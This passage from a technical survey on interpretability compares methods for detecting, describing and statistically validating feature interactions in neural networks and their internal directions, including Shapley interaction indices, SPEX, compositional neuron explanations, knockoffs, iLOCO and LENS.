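### What a negative value leaves open

The pair term at (1,1) is −1 both for OR and for a direction that activates on A unless B is present, where v({A}) is 1 and the other three scores are 0. In the OR, either feature is enough, so adding the other changes nothing, whereas in the second case B prevents A from activating the direction. An explanation that lists only pair values would be the same for both.

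In this small case, the single terms distinguish OR, where they are 1 and 1, from B switching A off, where they are 1 and 0. XOR also has single terms of 1 and 1, but its pair term is −2 because each feature switches the other off.

Oh, whose four-way comparisons appeared in the previous section, used this idea to label features by their effect on a model's output. If a feature has less effect in context than alone, he calls it redundant when the remaining features reproduce at least half of the lost effect, and gated otherwise. The same rules worked on Shapley interaction values once he added the Shapley credit of the remaining features. Their accuracy was then 88–91%, compared with 86–88% for his own measure. On real tables, 45–57% of feature pairs with nearly identical Shapley values received different labels.

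### Exact calculation with up to 20 features

Computing any of these indices requires v(S) for every subset, which takes 2ⁿ runs of the model. That is about a million runs for 20 features, about a billion for a 30-word sentence, and about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ for a table with 64 columns.

Even after all the runs are done, the arithmetic can be a bottleneck. Kim and Lee (2026) speed it up for Faith-Shap in *TT-FSI*. The formula for a group S adds corrections from larger groups T, and the size of each correction depends only on how many features S and T contain. An algorithm can therefore go through the features one at a time, tracking only two counts. Kim and Lee write this as a tensor train, which replaces one enormous matrix with a chain of small arrays, one per feature.

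They tested it on six tables with 8 to 20 features, calculating groups of up to three:

| Features | TT-FSI | SHAP-IQ, an existing program | Direct use of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.8 ms | 2.5 ms | 21.7 ms |
| 14 | 25 ms | 2.0 s | 6.9 s |
| 16 | 156 ms | Out of memory | Over an hour |
| 20 | 7.95 s | Out of memory | Over an hour |

The results matched the direct formula to within 10⁻¹⁴. With 14 features, programs that estimated the same values from 10,000 sampled subsets had typical errors of 0.15 to 0.40.

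These times don't include running the model. Kim and Lee averaged over 100 background rows for each subset, so the 20-feature table took about 105 million predictions before the eight-second calculation began. That is feasible for the small tree models and networks they explained, but not for a large language model. The time saved matters more for someone studying a whole layer, who can reuse the model runs but has to repeat the arithmetic for each neuron. At eight seconds each, the arithmetic for 4,608 neurons would take about ten hours.

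When the input is a graph, a surrogate model can replace most of the runs. *TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) fits a network of small arrays, one per atom and connected like the molecule, to the scores of a sample of subsets. The surrogate then gives Shapley values and interactions without further runs. With as few as 50 runs, its single-atom values had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to the exact ones. The method assumes that distant atoms affect each other mainly through those in between, and it needs a graph, which a sentence or a patient record doesn't come with.

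### Searching for a few strong groups

For longer inputs, one can assume that only a few groups of features matter and search for those. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, do this with a Fourier transform. For each group T, the coefficient is

F(T) = the average over all subsets S of (−1)^|S∩T| × v(S)

where |S∩T| is the number of features that S and T share. XOR at (1,1) has only two nonzero coefficients, ½ for the empty group and −½ for the pair. AND has four, each ¼ in size. This is the functional ANOVA decomposition from the start of the report, applied to features that are each masked half the time. Known formulas convert the coefficients into all the indices above.

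SPEX finds the large coefficients without checking every group:

1. It chooses the masks so that the groups fall into 256 bins, and a transform of the scores gives the sum of the coefficients in each bin. It does this for three different binnings.
2. If few coefficients are large, many bins contain just one large coefficient.
3. It repeats the runs with the masks shifted by a chosen set of features. The shift flips the sign of F(T) if T shares an odd number of features with that set, so the pattern of flips over several shifts reveals the members of T. The shifts come from an error-correcting code, which tolerates noise from the small coefficients.
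4. It uses the groups found so far to untangle the bins that contain several.

With 100 features, this method takes about 20,000 runs to find groups of up to five, although there are 79 million such groups. Kang and colleagues applied SPEX to inputs of up to about 1,000 features, from film reviews and two question-answering datasets. They measured accuracy by how well the recovered terms predicted the model's output on 10,000 new random masks. On long inputs, where listing every interaction was impossible, SPEX did up to 20% better than single-feature methods. In one example with 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction consisted of the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

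Negative values are also ambiguous in their case studies. For a picture of a dog with a basketball, they read negative interactions between parts of the dog as redundancy. For a trick version of the trolley problem, which GPT-4o mini got wrong 92.1% of the time, they found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both mentions of "trolley", and took it as a sign that the model had overfitted to the original puzzle. Both readings are plausible, but the negative sign alone doesn't distinguish redundancy from overfitting.

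SPEX can fail when the score is not sparse in this sense. For example, an AND of ten features has 1,024 coefficients of equal size, each about 0.001, and random masks would leave all ten features in place only once in 1,024 runs on average. SPEX would therefore be poorly suited to a latent that responds to a long, specific phrase.

### A cheaper search that can miss XOR

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of runs about tenfold by also assuming that when a group of features has a strong interaction, its subgroups have strong terms too. They checked this on 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. For each group with one of the largest coefficients, an average of more than 80% of the subgroups formed by removing one feature also had coefficients among the largest.

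ProxySPEX runs the model on randomly masked inputs, trains boosted decision trees to predict the scores, and extracts the Fourier coefficients from the trees. About 200 coefficients matched the accuracy of the full set. The inputs ranged from 60 image patches and words to reviews of 512 words. On new masks, the method predicted model outputs about 15% to 25% better than a linear model of single features. It took about a third of SPEX's total computing time for a small sentiment model and a fifth for a larger image-and-text model.

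XOR violates the assumption completely because it has a pair coefficient but no single-feature coefficients. Decision trees choose each split by how much one feature improves the prediction, and on XOR neither feature improves it at first. Random masking adds to the problem. Masking each word half the time creates exactly the balance at which the marginal effects cancel, even for words that are rare in ordinary text. Butler and colleagues confirmed the weakness in a simulation, where trees poorly fitted ten random groups of five features with no terms for their subgroups. A poor fit on new masks is at least a warning that the list of interactions is incomplete. SPEX is worth its extra runs for a direction suspected of computing XOR or parity.

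### Which contexts to test

Two features may interact only when many others are present, or only when few are. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, measured this by splitting the Shapley interaction index by context size. Their order-m interaction is the average contrast for a pair over all contexts of exactly m other features. "Order" here means the size of the context, not the size of the interacting group, which is always two.

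In image, text and point-cloud networks, interactions were strong when the context size m was small or large and weak in between. Deng and colleagues explain this by the number of contexts. With 20 features, each pair has one context of size 0 and one of size 18, but 48,620 of size 9. They prove that this variety makes the training signal for middle-order interactions noisy, so networks learn those interactions less easily. When they trained networks to favour particular orders, those that favoured small contexts generalised better and were more resistant to adversarial inputs, while those that favoured large contexts fitted the training data more closely.

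If internal directions behave in the same way, a search should start at the two extremes. ArchDetect, from the previous section, tests only these two. SPEX and ProxySPEX instead mask words at random. When they mask about half the words in a 300-word text, nearly every run keeps between 125 and 175 words, so they test each pair almost entirely in middle-sized contexts. Faith-Shap's weights also favour middle-sized contexts.

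But the low values at middle orders may be partly an effect of the measurement. At the lowest and highest orders there is only one context, so nothing can cancel. At middle orders, the order-m value averages thousands of contrasts, so large contrasts with opposite signs can cancel. Squaring each contrast before averaging, as in the previous section, would settle the question for a given direction. The published results are for network outputs.

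### Interactions at a middle layer

Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks*, measured input interactions inside a network. At each layer, they trained a linear classifier on the activations to do the network's own task, then used its log-odds for the correct class as v. For each group S of image patches or words, they calculated an AND interaction:

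I(S) = the sum over all T ⊆ S of (−1)^(|S|−|T|) × v(T)

For a pair, this is the interaction contrast at the baseline. The method also allows OR interactions, which take effect when any member of the group is present, and splits the activation into AND and OR terms in the way that gives the shortest list. XOR then becomes an OR term of +1 and an AND term of −1. A plain OR becomes one positive term instead of three terms (1, 1 and −1), which makes substitution easier to recognise. The method uses only a few selected patches or words per input to keep the number of subsets manageable.

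About 22 interactions per image had a sizable effect on the final output for handwritten digits, and about 46 for small colour photographs. In most networks, the early and middle layers built up the interactions that the output used, along with many it did not, which later layers removed. An explanation of a middle-layer direction may therefore need more interactions than an explanation of the output, and some of them may not affect the model's answer. Separately trained networks more often shared interactions that involved only a few features, and these interactions also changed less when the researchers added noise to the input.

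Two details of the design affect how far this carries over to a single direction. With two classes, the classifier's log-odds are an activation score plus a constant. With ten classes, as for the digits, the log-odds combine ten directions through a nonlinear function, which can itself create interactions. Cheng and colleagues also subtracted a learned correction from each masked score. The correction could be as large as 4% of the difference between the scores for the full and fully masked inputs. It removes noise but can also remove weak interactions. A researcher explaining one neuron or latent can avoid both complications by using its own score as v, without training a classifier.

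## Describing a direction with rules that combine features

An interaction score measures how strongly features act together, but a researcher still has to describe the combination in words. Other methods output the combination as a formula, such as "water AND NOT blue". Researchers developed these methods to explain the inside of networks, so the results below come from neurons and latents rather than final outputs.

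### Growing a formula

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended a 2017 method called Network Dissection, which labels each neuron with the single concept that best matches its activity. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Turn the activation into a yes or no. In an image model, the neuron counts as active at the pixels with its highest 0.5% of activations. In a language model, any activation above zero counts.
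2. Score each concept by intersection over union (IoU). This is the number of places where the neuron is active and the concept is present, divided by the number of places where at least one of these is true. A perfect match scores 1.
3. Keep the ten best concepts, extend each with every other concept using AND, OR or AND NOT, and keep the ten best results. Repeat until the formulas reach a maximum length. This is called a beam search, with a width of ten.

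Mu and Andreas applied the method to 512 neurons in a network that recognises scenes, using 1,105 concepts that people had marked on images. The mean IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. Network Dissection had labelled one neuron "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula for that neuron included several kinds of sports ground but excluded football fields, and its IoU was 0.17. They also inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while the rest were active for at least some unrelated concepts.

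A second experiment used concepts that were closer to raw features than marked concepts are. The model judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and most of the concepts were the presence of a particular word in one of the two sentences. One neuron's formula started with "man" in the first sentence AND NOT in the second. Its IoU was only 0.12, so the formula and the neuron's activity mostly didn't coincide. Another neuron's formula, based on "nobody" in the second sentence, had an IoU of 0.47. Mu and Andreas then changed "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", and the model wrongly predicted a contradiction. This supports the formula, although they checked the model's output rather than the neuron.

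### Why the search misses XOR

Beam search chooses its first concepts one at a time, so it can lose a pure interaction in the same way as marginal screening. These are the IoU values for the running example, where A and B are independent and each present in half the inputs:

| Direction | A alone | Irrelevant feature, present in half the inputs | Best formula the search can build |
|---|---|---|---|
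| AND | 0.50 | 0.20 | A AND B: 1 |
| OR | 0.67 | 0.43 | A OR B: 1 |
| XOR | 0.33 | 0.33 | A OR B: 0.67 |

For XOR, A scores no better than an irrelevant feature. With 1,000 such features in the table, a beam of ten would include A or B only about 2% of the time. An irrelevant feature present in 90% of inputs even ranks above both A and B, because its IoU with XOR is 0.47.

A wider beam would keep A and B but still not find XOR, because each step adds a single feature to the formula. The last step therefore fixes the formula's value on every input with that feature, or on every input without it. For example, "OR A" makes the formula true on every input with A, "AND NOT A" makes it false on those inputs, and "AND A" makes it false on every input without A. XOR can be true or false whether or not A is present, and the same holds for B, so no chain of these steps can produce it. The search would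 have to join two multi-feature formulas, as in (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A), or include XOR among its operators.

### Proving that a formula is the best

Beam search can also miss the best formula it can build. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2026) measured how often this happens for chains of up to three different concepts. With 1,198 concepts, there are about 15 billion such chains, and a beam search of width five checks about 54,000 of them.

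The algorithm avoids checking most formulas by calculating an upper bound on each one's IoU. Suppose a neuron is active at 100 places, of which 30 contain A and 20 contain B. A AND B can match at most 20 of the active places, so its IoU is at most 0.2. If the algorithm already has a formula with an IoU of 0.25, it can discard A AND B without computing the overlap. Longer formulas that begin with A AND B might still do better, so the algorithm also calculates an upper bound for those, assuming that further concepts add as many matches and as few errors as possible. It continues with the highest remaining upper bound and stops when none exceeds the best IoU it has found. The formula with that IoU must be optimal, because every discarded formula had an upper bound no higher than an IoU already guaranteed.

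For a ResNet-18 image network, the algorithm estimated the IoU of about 128 million candidates per neuron but computed it exactly for only 47 on average. It took 96 minutes per neuron, about the same as the original beam search.

| Network | Neurons where beam search missed the optimum | Their mean IoU with beam search | Their mean optimal IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
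| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

The gains are small. La Rosa and Gilpin treat a neuron with an IoU below 0.04 as uninterpretable, so even the optimal formula barely describes a typical DenseNet neuron in this group.

The formulas that beam search missed often contained AND or AND NOT, probably because an AND can join two concepts that are each much too broad and so score poorly until they are combined. The parts of a good OR usually score well separately. For one ResNet neuron, beam search returned "balcony interior OR control tower OR dinette", with an IoU of 0.088. The optimal formula was "(table AND dining room) OR balcony interior", with an IoU of 0.100. Beam search adds one concept at a time, so it can't reach this formula by starting from "balcony interior". It has to build "table AND dining room" first, and that pair may have dropped out of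 the beam before the search could add "balcony interior".

The guarantee applies only to chains of different concepts, so even the optimal algorithm can't express XOR. The algorithm also works best when many places carry exactly one label, because overlapping labels make the ceilings less precise. La Rosa and Gilpin warn that it can slow down on text for this reason. A patient table would have the same problem if most rows had many features present.

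### Rules over table columns

In *XNNTAB*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) describe latents in terms of raw table columns. They train a network on a table, train a sparse autoencoder on the network's last hidden layer, and connect the latents directly to the output, so that each class score is a weighted sum of latents.

To describe a latent, they mark the rows that activate it most strongly, then use Skope-rules, a program that extracts rules from decision trees, to separate the marked rows from the rest. Each rule is a list of conditions that must all hold. A rule must have a precision of 1, meaning that every row it selects is marked, and a recall of at least 0.2, meaning that it selects at least a fifth of the marked rows. They keep the rule with the highest recall. They try five activation thresholds for each dataset and use the one at which the most latents get a rule.

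Over seven datasets, the rules had 2.4 conditions on average and never more than three. These are some of the rules for census data on 48,842 people:

| Rule | Marked rows | Share the rule covers |
|---|---|---|
| Not married, education level below 13, capital gain at most 8,028 | 15,294 | 76% |
| Not married, aged 22 or under, works at most 32.5 hours a week | 3,975 | 38% |
| Occupation not "other service", capital gain above 14,682 | 1,658 | 33% |
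| Female, aged 18 or under, works at most 24.5 hours a week | 978 | 24% |
| Relationship not "other relative", capital gain above 26,532 | 226 | 82% |

The selected census rules each covered between 24% and 82% of the rows that strongly activate the corresponding latent. Some latents got no rule. The number of rules needed to explain one prediction depends on how many latents are active, which averaged about 3 on a spam dataset and 115 on a forest-cover dataset.

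A single rule of this kind can describe at most half of an XOR. "A and not B" has a precision of 1 but covers only half of the active inputs, and a second rule, "B and not A", is needed to cover the rest. Low coverage is therefore a reason to look for other rules before naming the latent after the first.

### Variables without a rule

In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) built an autoencoder that identifies the variables behind each latent but not how they combine. They applied it to networks that use 48 hours of intensive care records, with up to 135 variables, to predict outcomes such as death. Each of the autoencoder's 1,280 latents has up to four time windows (the "islands" of the title) and non-negative weights on a few variables. A language model labels each latent using its weights and the patient records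 that strongly activate it.

One latent labeled "vasopressor-dependent hyperlactatemia" has weights on capillary refill, lactate and a drug that raises blood pressure. The weights don't show whether the latent activates only when all three are present, when any one of them is, or in response to their sum. The autoencoder adds up contributions from the variables before applying a ReLU. Those contributions come from the network's activations, which may already combine information from several variables, so the sum is not a rule about the measurements themselves.

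A retraining experiment suggests that latents with similar main variables can respond to rather different patients. When Yeo and colleagues matched latents from separate training runs, 77% of the pairs shared at least two of their three main variables, compared with 1.2% of random pairs. Yet the correlation between the paired latents' activity across patients averaged only 0.41.

The variables can also mislead. A latent for severe acidosis gave weight to a type of insulin, perhaps only because diabetic patients often have acidosis. Another gave weight to a heart-failure marker that nobody had measured in any episode Yeo and colleagues examined. Four clinicians rated 30 labels between 4.07 and 4.40 out of 5 on average, so most labels seemed reasonable. Six labels received a rating of 2 or lower from at least one clinician. A common fault among these was too much detail, such as "cardiogenic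 shock" when the variables couldn't distinguish it from other kinds of shock.

### Scoring a description

A description's score should fall when the description is too narrow or too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues used two tests to check whether scoring methods do this. The missing labels test starts with a correct concept and randomly removes half of its labels. The extra labels test adds labels to inputs that don't contain the concept. Of 18 methods, only five passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score and AUPRC. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and AUPRC summarises precision and recall over all activation thresholds.

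AUROC and the difference in means, both common in marginal tests, failed. The reason is easy to see for a latent that scores 1 on exactly the 1% of inputs that contain a concept, and 0 elsewhere:

| Score | Correct labels | Half the labels missing | As many wrong labels as correct ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 1 | 0.995 | 0.50 |
| AUROC | 1 | 0.997 | 0.75 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
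| Recall | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The missing labels barely affect the first two scores because the inputs missing them join a group 199 times as large and hardly change its average.

A label is too broad if it leaves out a condition of an AND rule, and too narrow if it leaves out an alternative of an OR rule. For example, the label "A" has perfect recall for A AND B and perfect precision for A OR B. IoU penalises both errors, giving the label 0.50 for A AND B and 0.67 for A OR B.

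When precision is 1, recall equals IoU, so the coverage figures for the census rules are also IoUs. They are much higher than Mu and Andreas's IoUs, but the tasks differ too much for a fair comparison. Mu and Andreas matched formulas to pixels, whereas the census rules were matched to table rows, with an activation threshold chosen to produce as many rules as possible.

### What the threshold discards

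All these formulas and rules describe the activation after it is thresholded to yes or no, and thresholding can create a combination that isn't in the score. As with the JumpReLU latent described earlier, the additive average direction becomes "A AND B" with a high threshold and "A OR B" with a low one. Either formula then has an IoU of 1, but neither shows that each feature adds 0.5 to the score.

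The census latent for unmarried people aged 22 or under who work short hours may likewise just add up contributions from youth, short hours and being unmarried, with only people who have all three passing the threshold. Some conditions in a rule may also be there only to meet the precision requirement. For example, in the rule for large capital gains, "occupation not 'other service'" probably excludes just a few unmarked rows. To test whether a latent combines the features rather than adding their separate contributions, a researcher can compute the interaction contrast on its projection, before applying any threshold.

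### Chance fits and ties

Longer formulas tend to fit better even when the features are unrelated to the neuron. Suppose a neuron is active on a random 50 of 10,000 inputs, and there are 1,000 unrelated features, each present on 20 inputs. Typically, four or five of the features will share at least two inputs with the neuron by chance. A feature that shares exactly two has an IoU of 2/68 (0.029). Joining three such features with OR roughly doubles the score to 6/104 (0.058), if they don't overlap.

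Mu and Andreas report that the share of labels that applied to only one neuron rose from 42% for single concepts to 97% for formulas combining up to three. This could be evidence of specialisation, as they believe, but formulas fitted to noise would also differ from neuron to neuron. For this reason, Oikarinen and colleagues advise scoring a description on data that was not used to find it.

New data of the same kind may not settle a tie, however. For one neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", while the optimal algorithm of La Rosa and Gilpin returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit". The two formulas differ only for images of a ball pit in a dining room, and the dataset has none, so their IoU is the same. Beam search had already joined "ball pit" and "flower", so it could only apply the exclusion to both. Such ties made up between 2% and 27% of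 the cases in which the two algorithms returned different formulas, depending on the network. La Rosa and Gilpin note that formulas with quite different concepts can also have similar scores, and suggest reporting every formula within a set margin of the best.

### When a formula contains NOT

An AND NOT rule may describe real suppression or just a lack of overlap in the data. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two by intervening on the input. They count a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding that concept lowers the neuron's activation. For example, a network might recognise an Irish setter partly by the absence of another breed's snout.

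A network can exclude an unwanted concept by combining a negative weight from a unit that detects it with a positive input from elsewhere. With weights of 1 from A and −1 from B, the neuron ReLU(A − B) computes A AND NOT B.

IoU can greatly understate how much such a condition matters. Suppose A is present in half of all inputs and B, independently, in 1%. The label "A" already has an IoU of 0.99, so adding "AND NOT B" improves it by only 0.01, even though B switches the neuron off completely. A search could easily add a different term at its next step instead.

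The inputs that activate the neuron most won't reveal B either, because none of them contain it. Hesse and colleagues suggest finding the inputs with the lowest value before the ReLU, because the ReLU turns every negative value into zero. They also compute attributions for a class on images of other classes, where the suppressing concept is more likely to appear and should receive a negative attribution. Attributions can be noisy, so a negative one alone doesn't prove suppression. If B is a raw feature, a simple check is to add it to inputs that contain A and see whether the activation falls.

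## Deciding which detected interactions to believe

A trained model has some interaction between nearly every pair of features, because it fits the noise in its training data as well as the signal. Ranking pairs by interaction strength therefore always produces a top ten, even when the data contain no interactions, so a researcher needs a criterion for where to cut off the list.

One option is to simulate data without interactions, refit the model many times, and count how often a pair's interaction comes out as strong as it did in the real data. The number of refits needed grows with the number of pairs, as the number of shuffles does in a permutation test. Gao and Sun calculate that keeping three of the 1,225 pairs among 50 features would take about 63,000 refits, or five days for a model that trains in seven seconds. Three other approaches need far fewer refits, but their developers tested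 them on models that predict an outcome, not on internal directions.

### Knockoffs

A knockoff is a synthetic copy of a feature that serves as a control. Swapping any set of features with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged, so a knockoff of lactate has to correlate with blood pressure just as lactate does. The knockoffs must also provide no further information about the outcome once the real features are known. Generating them without looking at the outcome ensures this.

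Shuffling a column keeps its values but destroys its correlations with other columns. Suppose the outcome depends only on shock. A model may still give some weight to fever because it is correlated with shock, but a shuffled copy of fever carries no information about shock. Comparing fever with its shuffled copy would therefore make fever look relevant.

To select single features, the researcher trains one model on the real features and their knockoffs together, then subtracts each knockoff's importance from that of the original. For an irrelevant feature, this difference W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of features with W ≤ −t therefore estimates how many irrelevant ones have W ≥ t. The cutoff is the smallest t at which

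(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t)

is at most the target false discovery rate. With 20 features above t and one below −t, the estimated rate is 2/20, or 10%.

Chen, Noble and Lu (2023), in *DeepROCK*, extended this to pairs of features in neural networks. Their network connects each feature and its knockoff to a shared unit, with equal starting weights that compete during training. DeepROCK then scores every pair of columns except a feature with its own knockoff, and uses the pairs that contain a knockoff as controls. It estimates the number of false pairs above a cutoff by counting the pairs with at least one knockoff and subtracting twice the number with two. For example, two irrelevant features and their knockoffs form four scored pairs, all equally likely to score high. Three of these contain a knockoff and one contains two, so the subtraction gives 3 − 2 = 1, which matches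 the one pair without a knockoff.

This logic fails for raw interaction scores. Two features with strong main effects tend to get a high interaction score even when they act additively, and no control can match that score because a knockoff has no main effect. To correct for this, DeepROCK divides each pair's score by the geometric mean of the two features' individual importances. *Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents a later method, DIAMOND, which fits smooth curves that predict a pair's score from those importances and keeps only the residual.

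Chen and colleagues tested DIAMOND on the ten formulas from the Neural Interaction Detection study, with 20 irrelevant features added. At a target of 20%, DIAMOND controlled the false discovery rate with neural networks, transformers and boosted trees, but not when they left out the residual step. It also controlled the rate with shuffled copies in place of proper knockoffs, although it found fewer true pairs. The result with shuffled copies is weaker than it looks, because the simulated features appear to be independent, and a shuffled copy of an independent feature already meets both conditions for a knockoff.

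The findings also depended on the model. In data on 442 diabetes patients, three types of model showed an interaction between body mass index and triglycerides. A transformer instead showed interactions between blood pressure and high-density lipoprotein, and between age and sex. *Exploring the Cloud of Feature Interaction Scores in a Rashomon Set* warns more generally that models that predict about equally well can differ in how strongly their features interact.

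DIAMOND's cutoff can report false interactions too often when there are no interactions to find. Its formula leaves out the 1 that the single-feature version adds to the numerator, so it accepts a real pair whenever that pair ranks above every control. Real pairs make up a quarter of all the pairs DIAMOND scores. If every pair is equally likely to rank first, DIAMOND will report a false interaction at least 25% of the time, which exceeds a 20% target.

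In simulations by Gao and Sun with 50 features and only main effects, DIAMOND with boosted trees reported at least one false pair in 90% of runs. Nearly all the false pairs joined two features that both had main effects, so the residual step had not fully removed those effects.

### Refitting without the features

A more direct check is to see how much worse a model predicts without the features. Little, Zheng and Allen (2025), in *iLOCO*, refit the model without feature A, without feature B, and without both. If Δ is the increase in prediction error each time, the interaction score is

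Δ(A) + Δ(B) − Δ(A and B)

For the XOR direction with balanced features, the best model without A always predicts 0.5, which gives a mean squared error of 0.25. The error is the same without B and without both, so the score is 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.25. The score is 0.125 + 0.125 − 0.1875 = 0.0625 for AND and zero for the average. These scores equal the interaction energies from the two-way tables.

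With three or more features, iLOCO and the averaged table can differ. When features are independent and the loss is squared error, iLOCO's score for a pair is the sum of every interaction that contains both features, including three-way ones. Each pair in a three-way parity therefore scores 0.25, even though the averaged table shows no interaction for that pair.

This may explain why one version of iLOCO ranked the pair X₁–X₂ first about a quarter of the time in Little and colleagues' simulation with a product of three features. All three pairs within the product should have equal positive scores, so each should come first about a third of the time. Little and colleagues expected X₁–X₂ to show no interaction, and suggest instead that splitting the data made the results unstable.

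Correlation between features lowers the score. If A and B are identical and the outcome equals A, removing either one leaves the prediction error unchanged and removing both raises it by 0.25, so the score is −0.25. Little and colleagues use negative scores to find features that are important but redundant. Correlation can also cancel out the score of a real interaction, as it can with interaction information.

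iLOCO comes in two versions, both of which provide confidence intervals:

- iLOCO-Split trains the models on half the data and calculates the score for each row of the other half. Its interval assumes independent rows and no extreme outliers among these scores, and it applies only to the particular models trained.
- iLOCO-MP trains thousands of small models on random subsets of rows and features. To simulate removing A, it averages the models that never saw A, so it needs no refitting for each pair. Its interval also assumes that the subsets are small and numerous and that the models' predictions differ by a bounded amount.

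With 500 features and 10,000 rows, iLOCO-MP took about three minutes to score every pair, while Friedman's H² and Faith-Shap would each have taken more than six days. But in the main simulations each model used a subset of only two of the ten, so it could not represent a product of three features.

### Replication on separate data

If an interaction reflects the data rather than noise in one sample, a second model trained on new data should learn it too. Gao and Sun's method, LENS, tests this with two models, regardless of the number of feature pairs. It splits the data into three parts and uses the same algorithm to train a discovery model on one part and a confirmation model on another. The third part provides fresh inputs for the test.

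For each pair, LENS computes the residual table r in both models, which is the two-way table with the main effects removed. The strength of an interaction is the square root of its energy, written ‖r‖. The replication ratio is

θ = ⟨r_discovery, r_confirmation⟩ / ‖r_discovery‖²

where ⟨ , ⟩ multiplies the two tables cell by cell and takes the weighted average. With two binary features, θ is the confirmation model's interaction contrast divided by the discovery model's. Contrasts of 1 and 0.8 give a ratio of 0.8, and contrasts of 1 and −0.8 give −0.8. With larger tables, both models can have strong interactions and still have a ratio near zero if the patterns differ.

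Squaring one model's table counts its noise as interaction. Multiplying the tables of two independently trained models instead cancels that noise on average, because their errors are unrelated.

The French motor insurance data show the difference. Strengths are in units of the log claim rate.

| | Vehicle age and brand | Vehicle age and region |
|---|---|---|
| Strength in the discovery model | 0.151 | 0.060 |
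| Share of the pattern reproduced | 78% | 3% |
| Strength reproduced | 0.118 | 0.002 |
| Strength required | 0.038 | 0.015 |
| Decision | Keep | Reject |

The interaction between vehicle age and region ranked fifth of 36 pairs, so a researcher who kept the top five would have reported it. Both models had learned sizable adjustments for new cars in each region, but from relatively few cars, and the two sets of adjustments did not match. Across five splits of the data, the confirmation model reproduced at most 21% of the pattern.

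### Why replication needs a strength floor

A high ratio isn't enough, because two models can share an error that comes from the learning algorithm. Gao and Sun give the example of a decision tree with three leaves. Let x₁ and x₂ each be −1 or +1, and let the true function be the additive ax₁ + bx₂. If the tree splits on x₂ only where x₁ = 1, it computes

ax₁ + (b/2)x₂ + (b/2)x₁x₂

The last term is an interaction that isn't in the data, but the tree learns it from every sample, so the ratio is 1. The ratio also doesn't measure size, so it stays at 1 even if the shared pattern is negligible.

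LENS therefore requires the reproduced strength, θ × ‖r_discovery‖, to exceed the largest of three values:

- a quarter of the pair's own strength, which excludes strong patterns that barely replicate;
- a quarter of the typical strength across all pairs, taken as the root mean square;
- 2% of the standard deviation of the model's predictions, which matters when the model has learned no real interactions and every pair is weak.

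On data with only main effects, removing the 2% floor made LENS report false pairs in 93% of runs with boosted trees and in every run with neural networks. With the floor, the figures were 6% and 7%. But a higher floor also excludes real interactions. Gao and Sun call an interaction material if it changes predictions by at least 2% of their spread. With boosted trees, LENS found 91% of material interactions using the 2% floor and 64% using a 5% floor.

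Finally, LENS calculates a p-value for each pair from the fresh inputs and applies the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction to the whole list. All pairs share the same two models and the same inputs, so their p-values depend on each other. The correction allows for any such dependence by dividing the Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m for m pairs, or about 7.7 for 1,225 pairs. With thousands of inputs, changing the significance level from 0.01 to 0.2 left every list from the simulated data unchanged. The floor mostly determines which pairs are kept, so a researcher should choose it for the application.

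### How the methods compare

Gao and Sun ran the methods on simulated data with 20,000 rows. They used small decision trees for iLOCO-MP and boosted trees for the other methods. The first three columns of results come from data with 50 features, and the last two come from the ten benchmark formulas, which have 30 features.

| Method | No interactions: runs with a false finding | Three interactions: share found | Three interactions: false share of list | Ten formulas: share found | Ten formulas: false share of list |
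|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LENS | 10% | 100% | 1% | 62% | 0% |
| DIAMOND | 90% | 93% | 18% | 31% | 7% |
| iLOCO-Split | 45% | 100% | 98% | 60% | 67% |
| iLOCO-MP | 100% | 100% | 99% | 30% | 99% |

The ten formulas contain 104 interacting pairs, but many of them are very weak. Of the 64 material pairs, LENS found 91% and DIAMOND 45%. The definition of "material" favours LENS because it matches LENS's own floor. With a cutoff of 1%, LENS still found more, 76–81% compared with 38% for DIAMOND.

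iLOCO-Split's long lists do not mean that its confidence intervals are wrong. The intervals describe the errors of the particular models trained, and four separately trained models differ a little even when a feature is irrelevant. With enough test rows, those differences become significant.

Detected interactions are still hard to interpret when features are correlated. When Gao and Sun added noisy copies of two interacting features, LENS reported the true pair plus two pairs involving copies in 19 of 20 runs with boosted trees. The trees did use the copies, so the extra pairs accurately described the models but not the process that generated the data. In 56 of 60 runs with neural networks, LENS reported only the true pair. LENS also misses pairs whose interaction changes sign depending on a third feature, because it works with averaged tables.

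### What changes for an internal direction

In these tests, noise comes from training a model on a finite sample. The score s(x) of an internal direction is a fixed function that anyone with the network can evaluate. If its two-way table is not additive, the network has that interaction, regardless of why it learned it. The researcher needs only enough inputs to estimate the table accurately and a minimum effect size to exclude interactions too small to matter.

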